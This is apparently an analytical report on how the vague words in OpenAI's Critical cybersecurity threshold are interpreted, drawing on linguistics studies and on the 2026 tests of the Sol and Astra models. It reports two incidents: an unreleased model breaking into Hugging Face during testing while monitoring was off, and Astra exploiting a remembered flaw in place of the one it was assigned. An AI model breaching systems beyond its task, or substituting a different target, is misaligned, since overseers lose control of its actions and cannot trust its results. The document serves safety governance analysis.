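# Interpreting Vague Words in AI Capability Thresholds When a Decision Depends on Them

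## What is a capability threshold, and what depends on it?

A capability threshold is a description of something an AI model might one day be able to do. Developers write thresholds in advance and promise to respond if a model reaches one, for example by strengthening safeguards, delaying the model's release or halting its development. One threshold might describe a model that can guide a beginner through making a known biological weapon, and another a model that can break into well-defended computers on its own. Developers publish their thresholds and the matching responses in a policy called a safety framework.

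Developers use tests called evaluations to find out what a model can do. For example, a developer might give the model a set of software flaws to exploit and count the successes. The developer publishes the results with the model in a report called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with chapters on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), hallucinations and alignment, and its assessment against the thresholds starts on page 71.

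Capability thresholds are written in ordinary English, with words such as "many" and "hardened". Someone has to decide what those words cover before a test result can determine whether a model is released.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI dated the first version of its framework 18 December 2023 and called it "a living document" (OpenAI, 2023). Version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced it on 15 April 2025. It dropped the terms "low" and "medium", which OpenAI said had played no operational part. OpenAI had earlier said that it would release nothing above "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025), but under version 2 it may release a model rated High once adequate safeguards are in place.

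The framework tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", while Critical ones bring a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". The framework does give numbers for severe harm: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

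In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI gives two ways a model could do this. It could automate whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets", or it could find and exploit "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" automatically. A hardened target is one that its owners have configured or built to resist attack, and one disputed question is how much resistance is enough.

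A model crosses the Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with tools, it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" and can do so "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". (A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the people who maintain the software, and an exploit is a working method of using a flaw.) The second is that it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" and can do so "against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal".

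A High rating in cybersecurity commits OpenAI to tighter security around the model, to safeguards against misuse before outsiders get it, and to safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) before large-scale use inside the company. A Critical rating also affects development. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards adequate to that level. Version 2 of the framework contains no such standards, and the examples in its appendix are for High only. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High cybersecurity wording "pretty vague" and said the Critical threshold sounded "extremely high". Within seventeen months, OpenAI had a model that it judged to be over the Critical threshold.

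### From the words to a decision

Getting from a danger to a decision about a model takes judgment at each of four steps: wording the threshold, testing the model, determining whether it has reached the threshold, and choosing a response.

The wording starts from a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, not possible with existing tools, and either immediate or irreversible. The drafters then describe the ability that would make the harm possible. This description is a proxy for the broader idea of an unprecedented threat, and a model can meet one without meeting the other. Suppose a model, with some help from a person, finds a fatal flaw in one program that nearly every hospital runs. That could be an unprecedented threat, but it would not fit a description that requires the model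 to find flaws in "many" systems without human help.

To check whether a model has reached a capability threshold, OpenAI uses automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. It sets an indicative threshold for each test, a score that it treats as a sign, but not proof, that the model may have reached the capability threshold. It checks the automated results with slower "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or studies by outside evaluators. To approximate a determined attacker, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working on a task). Even then, it regards a single round of results as a lower bound on the model's capability, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model. Testers can't run a test on hardened critical systems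 in general, so they pick a particular browser or operating system, and in practice that choice settles what "hardened" covers.

The scores go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that advises OpenAI's leadership. The committee does not treat them as a finding, but uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If a model stays below the indicative scores, the committee "may" conclude that it has not crossed the threshold, or it may ask for more research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU law, explains that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, although passing them does not establish that it has. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is cautious,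 but it also requires the committee to judge how much evidence is enough to rule a crossing out.

Once a model is rated High, OpenAI may release it if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but no general figure defines what is sufficient. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if OpenAI announces the change publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

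The difficult words at the Critical level are "halt" and "specified", and OpenAI had to act on them in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. It listed stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitoring of every Astra agent, and paused the internal activities that did not yet meet them, but it did not stop all work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" development, as the framework required, but the framework's verb is "halt". OpenAI's conduct fits the text if its list of controls counted as specifying a Critical standard, or if being unable to rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level is different from finding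 that it had. A stricter reader could hold that all development of Astra should have stopped until OpenAI had specified a standard for that level.

### Vague, ambiguous or unknown

People who disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold may be disagreeing about quite different things.

The word "many" in the Critical threshold is vague, meaning that it has borderline cases that no further fact about the model would settle. One hardened system is clearly not many and five hundred clearly is, but a model that can exploit six, or perhaps fifteen, is a borderline case. More testing can't resolve it, so someone has to draw a line or decide the case without one.

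An ambiguous sentence has two or more distinct readings. The High threshold's entry on cybersecurity contains one. OpenAI wrote that models able to bypass its technical safeguards could compromise its control of all other risks "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The same entry requires safeguards against misalignment, which could mean that every High model needs them or that only those with long-range autonomy do. A model with strong hacking skills and little autonomy would need the safeguards only on the first reading. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by rewording the entry, without learning anything new about its models.

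Uncertainty about what a model can do is different again, since it would remain even if every word were clear. On 7 August OpenAI had strong preliminary results for Astra and expert opinions, but it was still testing. More evidence was the right remedy, and it soon came. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. But the phrase "cannot rule out" does not show which kind of doubt an assessor has. They could use it because they lack results, or because they have all the results but doubt whether these amount to "many".

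### What each mistake costs

Finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold delays a developer's work. In mid-August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure environments. The finding on Astra was only part of the cause. The two-week pause followed an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied Astra's release on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

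The extra computing power used for monitoring is easier to trace to the finding. On 7 August OpenAI extended its monitoring to all internal use of Astra with tools. It estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the model for the monitored work, with wide variation between workloads. It later monitored customers' tool use as well.

Treating a threshold as crossed also affects customers. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI warned everyone else that its safety checks would sometimes block legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If a developer wrongly concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, it harms people including defenders who would have used the model to repair software before attackers got to it.

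If a developer fails to recognize that a model has crossed a threshold, the safeguards that depend on that finding are not applied. The worst case in OpenAI's framework is a catastrophe in which people acting alone use a model to hack military or industrial systems. In the much milder case of the Hugging Face break-in, a low estimate of a model's ability helped to keep monitoring off. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring was not running on the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. It had not classed the model as Critical, so the case does not prove that a threshold was missed.

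When a model is found to have crossed a threshold, the burden is immediate and falls mostly on the developer. A missed crossing may cause harm only months later, or never, and any harm falls mostly on outsiders. The developer also interprets the threshold's wording.

### Which text is in force

OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not do so. On 18 August 2026, while Astra's classification was still undecided, the company said that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical under version 2. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify" new documentation for training runs.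 OpenAI had not published a version 3 by early December, so version 2 remains in force.

The Critical cybersecurity wording has not changed either. OpenAI restated both halves in August and again in September, leaving out only the opening condition that the model is "tool-augmented". The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses nearly the same text under the name "Tier 3". That document is OpenAI's official framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, so the wording now also has a legal role. OpenAI was still using the levels in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card in which OpenAI placed both of those newer models at Critical for cybersecurity.

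OpenAI's summaries for general readers are looser than the threshold itself. When OpenAI announced the finding on Astra, it said the model could discover unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them in "many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". That sentence omits "all severity levels" and the condition that the systems be critical. It also weakens "without human intervention", because a person who chose the target, set up the test and restarted it after a crash would have intervened without guiding each step.

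## What can "many", "hardened" and "without human intervention" mean?

The first condition in the Critical cybersecurity threshold is that a model with tools can, "without human intervention", develop zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems". The exploits must be "of all severity levels". Each of these phrases can mean several things.

### "Many": a number or a share

The linguist Barbara Partee argued in "Many Quantifiers" (1989) that "many" has two readings. On the cardinal reading it means a large number, and on the proportional reading it means a large share of some set. Suppose 1,000 hardened critical systems exist and a model can exploit 40 of them. Those 40 may well count as "many" on the cardinal reading, but they don't on the proportional reading because they are only 4% of the total.

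The linguists Schöller and Franke, in *How many manys?*, write the two readings as formulas. Let A be the set of hardened critical systems and B the set of systems that the model can exploit, so that |A ∩ B| is the number of systems in both sets. "Many As are Bs" is then true:

- on the cardinal reading, if |A ∩ B| ≥ x
- on the proportional reading, if |A ∩ B| / |A| ≥ k

Partee left the cutoffs x and k open, so "many" is vague as well as ambiguous. A reader has to choose between the two formulas, and either one leaves borderline cases. Linguists still disagree about whether the word has two meanings or one that people apply to both numbers and shares. Schöller and Franke fitted both accounts to data from 34 contexts and found that they performed almost equally well. This dispute makes little difference to the Critical threshold, since someone still has to decide whether to count the systems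 or calculate a share.

OpenAI wrote "many", which could mean a large number or a large share. "Many of the systems" would have pointed to a share. OpenAI's description of the associated risk refers to exploits "for all software", which favors a large share. But nobody has a list of every hardened critical system in the world, so a tester can only calculate the share of the systems it chose to test, and that share depends on which systems it chose.

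Whether a model can exploit "many" systems also depends on what counts as one system. A hospital program with a fatal flaw is one system if we count software products, but thousands if we count installations. A model that could exploit only that program would fall short of "many" by the first count but might easily reach it by the second.

### "Many" compared with what?

How large a number has to be also depends on what people expect. A man with "many children" probably has four to seven, while a professional basketball team that scored "many points" probably scored at least 100. These examples come from Schöller and Franke (2015), in *Semantic values as latent parameters*, who tested a rule that Herbert Clark had suggested and Tim Fernando and Hans Kamp had formalized. Under this rule, "many" means more than one would expect, and it starts at the smallest number n for which

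P(n or fewer) > θ

Here P is the probability the reader gave each outcome beforehand, and θ (theta) is part of the meaning of "many" and has the same value in every context.

Suppose a reader compares a model with a skilled human team that has a month to work, and θ is 0.69, one of Schöller and Franke's later estimates. The reader thinks the team has a 68% chance of breaking into two systems or fewer and an 86% chance of breaking into three or fewer. Three is the smallest number for which the chance exceeds 69%, so "many" starts at three. Another reader thinks more highly of the team and puts the chance at 61% for six or fewer and 74% for seven or fewer, so for this reader "many" starts at seven.

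Schöller and Franke tested the rule in 15 everyday contexts. They asked 80 people how likely various amounts were, 350 people whether "few" or "many" suited a given amount, and 60 people what amount a speaker probably had in mind. A value of θ around 0.75 was credible for 11 of the 15, but no single value worked for all of them. One context that didn't fit described a man who had lived with his parents for "many years" before moving out. The researchers suspected that participants were unsure whether to compare him with people who leave home as children or as adults.

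The Critical threshold also leaves the comparison open. A reader could compare the model with one expert, a government's hacking team or earlier models. If the comparison were with earlier models, the number of exploits needed for "many" would rise as each generation raised expectations, even though any given number would be no less dangerous.

### How people interpret "many"

Schöller and Franke also looked at shares, giving 160 people short stories such as one in which Ed arrives at a flat, either hungry or full, and eats many of the 9 or 12 muffins on the table. Participants guessed how many he ate. Across 16 stories, the average guess was 58% of the items when the story made a low number likely. When the story made a high number likely, the average was 73% for plain "many" and 67% for "many of the". Schöller and Franke concluded that no fixed share could explain these answers.

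An earlier experiment found no such effect. In *A Psychological Investigation of the Use and Interpretation of English Quantifiers*, Moxey (1986) first found that students expected, on average, 66% of guests to enjoy a residents' Christmas party and a political speech to influence 50% of its audience. In the next experiment, participants read that "many" guests had enjoyed the party or that the speech had convinced "many" listeners. They took "many" to mean 55% of the guests and about 59% of the listeners, so the higher expectation did not produce a higher answer. The situation made no significant difference across all eight expressions tested, which included "few" and "a lot". But only about eight people read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on "many" alone.

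Both experiments measured what a speaker probably meant, which can be well above the lowest number that would count. Égré and Cova (2015), in *Moral asymmetries and the semantics of many*, asked about the lowest number directly. They first told 50 French speakers about a school fire in which five of ten children died. Everyone asked about the deaths first agreed that many children had died, but only 12% of those asked about the survivors first agreed that many had survived. They then asked 40 other people where "many" would start. The average answers to the first question each person saw were 3.5 deaths and 7.2 survivors.

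In an English version with 240 people and a sinking boat, the average answers to the first question were 30% of passengers for deaths and 55% for survivors. Varying how likely the passengers were to survive made no significant difference to either cutoff. The cutoffs here seem to depend on how bad the outcome is, and not only on how surprising it is.

What counts as "many" can depend on whether a reader sees the same cybersecurity test results as bad or good. A reader who sees exploitable systems as possible disasters might call four out of ten "many", while one who sees them as flaws that defenders can now repair might require seven.

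People also interpret "many" differently for reasons unrelated to the story. Ramotowska, Haaf and colleagues (2024), in *Most quantifiers have many meanings*, modeled yes-or-no judgments about five expressions, including "many". Their model separates where a person puts the cutoff from how blurred that cutoff is. Two committee members could therefore agree about every test result and about the comparison, but still disagree about what counts as "many".

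None of these participants was applying a safety policy, so the percentages don't indicate what OpenAI meant by "many". They are better evidence that the word's ordinary meaning is too imprecise to decide a close case.

### "Hardened"

Administrators can harden a system to varying degrees by removing software they don't need, restricting what each user and program may do, and turning on protections.

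Modern software comes with some protections turned on. A browser, for example, usually runs web pages in a sandbox, which separates them from the rest of the computer. An attacker who finds a flaw in the page-handling code often needs a second flaw to get out of the sandbox. On a lenient reading, an up-to-date browser with its default settings is hardened, because its makers built it to resist attack.

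On a stricter reading, a system is hardened only if its owner has turned on every protection the vendor offers. Some protections are off by default, often because they are slow or inconvenient. Apple's Lockdown Mode for the iPhone, for example, blocks most types of message attachment and turns off some web features, which leaves less code to attack. An exploit that works against the default settings may fail against the same product with every protection turned on.

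The strictest reading also requires active defenders, people who watch a network, investigate alarms and shut intruders out. This requirement fits the second condition of the Critical threshold better than the first. The first condition is about developing exploits in hardened "systems", which an attacker can do on a private copy of the software where no defender is watching. The second is about attacking hardened "targets", and a target can be a whole organization, including its security staff. A test without defenders could therefore be fair for the first condition but poor for the second.

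OpenAI wrote "reasonably hardened targets" in the High threshold but dropped "reasonably" in the Critical one. If the change was deliberate, targets must be better defended to count for Critical than for High, and default settings seem closer to "reasonably hardened" than to "hardened". The definition of Critical as a threat "with no ready precedent" supports this reading, since human experts already break into browsers with default settings. But the change may have been stylistic, and a model that did the experts' work on a large scale without them could be unprecedented even if every target had default settings.

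The strict reading could also miss dangerous models, because the more protection "hardened" requires, the fewer real systems it covers. If most hospitals and factories run their computers with default settings or worse, a model could cause the kind of catastrophe that the threshold is meant to catch without defeating a fully protected machine.

### "Critical systems" and "all severity levels"

A critical system could be one whose failure would directly cause serious harm, such as the controls of a power station. It could also be software that many other systems depend on, such as a common operating system, even though most copies run on ordinary laptops. OpenAI mentions "military or industrial systems" and its own infrastructure in its description of the risk. This supports the first reading, but an attacker might well reach an industrial system through a common operating system.

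"Real-world" rules out puzzles built for a hacking contest. It is less clear whether the term also rules out a laboratory copy of real software. A reading that excluded copies would make the condition very hard to test, because testers can't lawfully attack a working power station without permission.

Security researchers commonly grade flaws from low to critical severity, according to how easy they are to use and how much damage they allow. The phrase "all severity levels" has at least three readings:

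- The model can produce exploits at every level, counting all the systems together.
- It can produce exploits at every level in each of the many systems.
- It can produce exploits up to and including the most severe.

Read literally, either of the first two readings would exclude a model that found only the most dangerous flaws and no minor ones. There is no obvious reason to want that result, so the third reading is the most sensible, even though it departs furthest from the words. The second is by far the most demanding, because a well-built system with no low-severity flaws left to find would not count toward "many".

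### "Without human intervention"

People take part in every test of a model, and they can do so in at least five ways.

Someone has to give the model its task. The second Critical condition allows this, since the model there starts with "only a high level desired goal", and the first condition presumably does too. But prompts differ in how much help they contain. "Find a way into this browser" leaves all the work to the model. If a prompt names the faulty component and describes similar past flaws, the person who wrote it may already have done the hardest part.

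The threshold refers to a "tool-augmented" model, so providing tools does not in itself count as human intervention. What a tool contains still matters, though, because it can include human expertise. A debugger, which lets the model inspect a running program, is standard equipment for any security researcher, whereas a ready-made program for escaping one particular sandbox would give the model part of the answer.

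A person may supervise the run for safety. A supervisor who only watches contributes nothing to the result. The case is less clear if the supervisor must approve each command. Automatic approval adds no skill, but a supervisor who blocks bad commands may steer the model toward better ones.

An expert may also check the results. Confirming after the run that an exploit works does not help to make it. If the expert tells the model halfway through that the exploit failed, that is useful feedback, but an automatic checker could give the same message and would count as a tool.

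The clearest case of intervention is redirection, where a person tells a stuck or mistaken model to try something else. Even redirection ranges from "keep going" to an expert's hint about where the flaw is.

Other parts of OpenAI's framework partly clarify "without human intervention". The Critical threshold for biology describes a model that people can connect to laboratory equipment and that then completes the work "without human intervention", so setting up the equipment evidently does not count as intervention. For long-range autonomy, which OpenAI studies but does not treat as a tracked category, the framework uses the phrase "without being directed by a human". Direction is narrower than intervention, since a person can intervene without directing the model. Because OpenAI chose the broader word for the Critical threshold, a strict reader can argue that a model does not meet it if a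 person intervenes at all, even without directing the model.

The threshold's purpose suggests a more lenient reading of "without human intervention", at least for misuse. OpenAI is worried about a catastrophe caused by "unilateral actors". A person acting alone could redirect the model, so a model that occasionally needs unskilled help would be nearly as dangerous in their hands as one that needs none. If the model needs an expert's hint, the shortage of experts still limits the harm. But if a model attacks computers against everyone's wishes, needing any human help limits it, because nobody would be trying to help.

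### An invented example with eight readings

In this invented example, testers let a model attack ten critical systems, giving it a general goal and a standard set of tools each time. An attempt succeeds if the model produces a working zero-day exploit, and all the exploits it produces are severe enough to count.

- Six systems have default hardening, and the model succeeds against five.
- Three systems have all of the vendor's protections turned on, and the model succeeds against one.
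- One system has active defenders, and the model fails.

A person had to redirect the model in one of the five successes against default hardening and in the only success against full protections.

Suppose "many" means either at least three systems or more than half of them. "Hardened" covers either all ten systems or only the last four, and "without human intervention" either allows redirection or does not. Together, these readings give eight combinations.

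| Systems that count as hardened | Is redirection allowed? | Successes | "Many" = at least three | "Many" = more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | Yes | 6 of 10 | Crossed | Crossed |
| All ten | No | 4 of 10 | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Only the last four | Yes | 1 of 4 | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Only the last four | No | 0 of 4 | Not crossed | Not crossed |

The facts about the model are the same in every row, and it has crossed the threshold under three of the eight combinations of meanings. This doesn't imply a three in eight chance that it has crossed the threshold, because there is no reason to treat the combinations as equally plausible.

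The meaning of "hardened" affects the outcome most. If only the last four systems count as hardened, the model has not crossed the threshold, whatever the other words mean. More than half of four is at least three, so the two readings of "many" also become the same test. How redirection is treated changes the outcome only when all ten systems count and "many" means more than half. Anyone settling this dispute should therefore start with "hardened" and could leave redirection until later.

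Whether the model's result counts as "many" also depends on the cutoff chosen. With all ten systems counted and redirection allowed, the model's 60% is just above the average guess of 58% in Schöller and Franke's low-expectation stories, but below both of their high-expectation averages. Four successes would be enough to meet Égré and Cova's average cutoff for deaths (3.5 out of ten), but six would not meet their cutoff for survivors (7.2).

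The result also depends on which systems the testers choose. If they add four systems with active defenders and the model fails against all of them, its success rate drops from 6 of 10 to 6 of 14, or 43%. That is no longer more than half, even though the model's abilities haven't changed. Four such systems are also too few to show how well the model does against actively defended systems in general. If "many" instead means a fixed number, such as three, a model that succeeds against only one system in a hundred will probably reach it if the testers try enough systems.

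## How did OpenAI test for its Critical cybersecurity threshold?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI applied its Critical cybersecurity wording to two models and came to opposite conclusions. On 9 July it ruled out that GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time, had reached the threshold, and on 1 September it announced that GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI tested the two models differently, which could explain some of the difference between the findings.

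### GPT-5.6 Sol in July

The main test for the Critical level in July was VulnLMP. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave Sol the source code of widely used, hardened software, including browsers, and a scaffold that could run many lines of research at once. Sol had to choose where to look, discard false leads and try to turn a real flaw into a working exploit. A separate verifier checked the results. A crash counted only as a lead. For stronger evidence, the result had to be reproducible and the verifier had to confirm that the flaw mattered for security.

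OpenAI looked for a functional "full chain" exploit, one that completes an attack from start to finish, or another result that the verifier confirmed as Critical-level. Sol produced neither. Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI wrote that Sol could not produce "functional critical severity exploits" in any of the projects "in standard configurations". OpenAI applied the same conclusion to two smaller models, Terra and Luna, because they had scored lower than Sol on other tests.

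Sol made partial progress. It kept up its research for several days, found credible flaws in hardened software and, in its best runs, gained some control over the vulnerable program. It got further with one flaw than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which had only made the program crash. OpenAI thought Sol mainly lacked judgment about which leads deserved more work and how to turn a crash into something an attacker could use.

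OpenAI treated these partial results as evidence that Sol was High but not Critical. The word "functional" in the threshold supports that conclusion, because an attacker can't break into a system with an unfinished exploit. But the results are weaker evidence about what Sol could have done with more time or a better scaffold.

A count of zero is not "many" on any reading, so OpenAI didn't have to choose a cutoff. Testing against standard configurations also strengthened the conclusion, since a model that fails against those would presumably fail against stronger protections. Human help may have strengthened it too. OpenAI wrote that Sol worked within campaigns that were "supervised and redirected over time", but didn't specify whether people or software redirected them. If people did, Sol failed even with help that the threshold arguably doesn't allow.

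Sol had more success in tests by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in FrontierCyber, which uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. One zero-day Sol found let a person with read-only access to a popular database run commands on its server. Irregular estimated that an experienced practitioner would typically need several days to find and exploit it. Another let a malicious app read and change other apps' files on several current phone models, even with the latest security updates.

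Someone who counts any up-to-date product as hardened could argue that Sol had already developed zero-day exploits in hardened systems, and that it missed the threshold only on the "many" and "all severity levels" requirements. Irregular evidently used "hardened" more strictly, since it wrote that the systems in FrontierCyber keep their production defenses but also that Sol showed "clear limitations against hardened targets". It added that GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe of the flaws.

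For attacks on whole networks, OpenAI had results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization that tested Sol on two simulated networks. Sol completed one in 7 of 10 attempts. It never completed the other, which had some extra hardening, but it reached step 21 of 23 three times. AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security once it had a way in. Weak security is close to the opposite of "hardened", so this result was no reason to rate Sol as Critical.

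### GPT-6 Astra in August and September

On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and published no scores. On 1 September, it did not separate its new results from the earlier ones, so outsiders can't tell which results led it from doubt to a finding.

Some of the evidence came from automated tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. OpenAI discounted this score because the flaws might have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and exploited a different one from memory instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this version too, and found and used two zero-days while doing so.

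OpenAI also ran Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges based on the kinds of software in its internal systems. All but one of the flaws in the challenges were zero-days. Astra solved ten of the challenges and Sol solved one.

OpenAI's security experts supervised the tests that most closely matched the wording of the threshold. People who use AI to look for software flaws normally suggest where to look, share what they know and steer the AI away from dead ends. OpenAI barred its experts from doing any of this. They could supervise Astra only for safety and to validate its results.

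Astra received a goal, the target's source code, working copies of the target and common research tools. It also had web access and could use up to 64 additional agents. OpenAI used its standard coding scaffold at a very high reasoning setting.

One target was a widely used browser. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the official stable release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

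The other target was the core of an operating system in a hardened configuration. Within 12 hours, Astra had a working exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and withheld the names and configurations of both products because some systems may still be unpatched. The secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking how hardened the two products were.

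### What Irregular found

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the most detailed outside comparison available when OpenAI released the model. Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, while Sol solved 34. Irregular ran both models on the same version of the benchmark, so 34 is a better baseline than Sol's earlier result of 19 of 197. Sol's success rate rose from 10% to 15% between the two versions although the model was the same, which shows how much a score can depend on the choice of systems and the test set-up.

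Irregular sorts the challenges by how difficult it expects them to be:

| Expected difficulty | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

There were only seven Elite challenges, so these scores of zero are weak evidence about a model's limits. Both models also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the categories, which are predictions, evidently don't reliably rank systems by how well they resist these models.

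Irregular concluded that Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems". It also reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets, a phrase it did not define. In one case study, Astra exploited a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox, so the exploit alone would not have fully compromised an ordinary copy.

Irregular's result seems to conflict with that of OpenAI's own experts, who reported that Astra had broken into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Both can be right, because Irregular may have tested different products or may require more protection before it calls a system "fully hardened". OpenAI may also have given Astra more time or computing power per target. But if "hardened" in the threshold means that every available protection is on, Irregular's result counts against the finding, and OpenAI has not published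 enough detail to answer it.

### The wording beside the tests

Most of OpenAI's evidence concerns the threshold's first condition, on developing zero-day exploits. This table compares the condition's phrases with what OpenAI tested.

| Phrase | Sol | Astra | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Partial results in VulnLMP | Working exploits for a browser and an operating system | Little |
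| "of all severity levels" | OpenAI looked for critical severity | Severe exploits, with no breakdown by level | Whether minor flaws must be included |
| "many" | None in VulnLMP | Two expert-led targets, plus automated tests | How many are enough |
| "hardened" | Standard configurations | An official browser release and a hardened operating system | Whether every protection must be on |
| "real-world critical systems" | Widely used software | Copies of widely used software in a laboratory | Whether industrial or military systems are needed |
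| "without human intervention" | Supervised and redirected | Supervised, with one further request | Whether the request counts |

OpenAI resolved some of these questions through its choice of tests. For both models it looked for severe exploits, which fits the sensible reading of "all severity levels" as "up to and including the most severe". It also treated common software such as browsers as critical, even though browsers don't control physical infrastructure such as power stations. The catastrophe scenarios in Astra's system card support this choice. They include an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system and the disruption of industrial controls.

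The meaning of "hardened" matters more for Astra than it did for Sol. Sol failed against standard configurations, which is good evidence that it can't defeat stronger ones, so OpenAI could rule it out without deciding how much protection "hardened" requires. Astra succeeded against the official release of a browser, so to find that it met the condition, OpenAI needed either to count that release as hardened or to have evidence from stricter configurations. The operating-system test may have supplied some of that evidence, since OpenAI described the test's configuration as hardened, but it is a single case.

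### Are two targets "many"?

Two is not many in ordinary English, and it is unclear how many targets OpenAI's experts tried. OpenAI mentioned "several" long evaluations on real software "including" a browser and an operating system, so there may have been others it didn't describe. Nobody outside the company can calculate a share without the total.

OpenAI also had the automated tests and Irregular's results. Astra solved 86 challenges in FrontierCyber, which could well be "many" if the word means a large number. The case is weaker if it means a large share, because Astra solved only 38% of the challenges in FrontierCyber and 45% in Sandbox Bench, where it solved ten. Neither figure is a count of hardened critical systems, though. FrontierCyber includes some challenges that a model can solve with a known flaw, and at least one that ran without a normal protection. Sandbox Bench consists of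 puzzles like those in a hacking contest, and OpenAI built it partly to find where its own software needed more hardening.

A better argument is to treat the browser and the operating system as a sample. Their makers spend heavily on security, so a model that can defeat both can probably defeat plenty of other systems with weaker protection. This inference depends on how well Astra's skill transfers from one kind of software to another, but its results in Sandbox Bench were uneven. It solved four of the five challenges involving runtimes, which run other programs' code, but only five of the 14 involving parsers, which read files. If "many" means a large number, uneven skill is not a serious problem for the argument, because Astra can fail against most systems and still succeed against a lot of them. If it means a large share, two successes are too few to support the conclusion.

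Someone counting installations instead of products could reach "many" with the browser exploit alone.

### Did the experts intervene?

When OpenAI's experts asked Astra to adapt its browser exploit, they told it that it still had work to do on a better protected version, which it had apparently not realized. On a strict reading of "without human intervention", this disqualifies the browser exploit. Only the operating-system exploit would remain, and "many" is even harder to defend with only one success.

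The best reply is that the experts were correcting their own mistake, since they had given Astra the wrong copy of the browser. If they had started with the official release, Astra would have found out for itself whether its exploit worked, and they wouldn't have needed to make a second request. That request named a new target, much as the first prompt had, and OpenAI's rules did not allow the experts to suggest how to attack it.

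The second request still makes the result harder to interpret. Astra began those last 12 hours with an exploit that worked against an easier version. It had built that exploit itself, but working on an easier version first can help, and nobody knows whether Astra would have succeeded if it had faced the official release from the start. A new run on the official release, with no second request, would have settled this with perhaps two more days of testing, but OpenAI has not reported one.

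The test also differs slightly from the threshold because OpenAI described "minimal human interaction" beyond the first prompt, rather than none. It didn't list the interactions, although the rule against sharing ideas suggests that they were minor. On the more lenient reading, which rules out only human contributions of skill or direction, both exploits probably qualify.

### Which of the two conditions did Astra meet?

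OpenAI quoted both conditions on 1 September and again in Astra's system card, but did not say which one Astra had met. The expert-led tests mostly concern the condition on zero-day exploits. The other condition concerns attacks that use "novel strategies" when the model is given only a general goal. It doesn't contain the word "many", so anyone who thinks two exploits are too few might prefer to rely on it.

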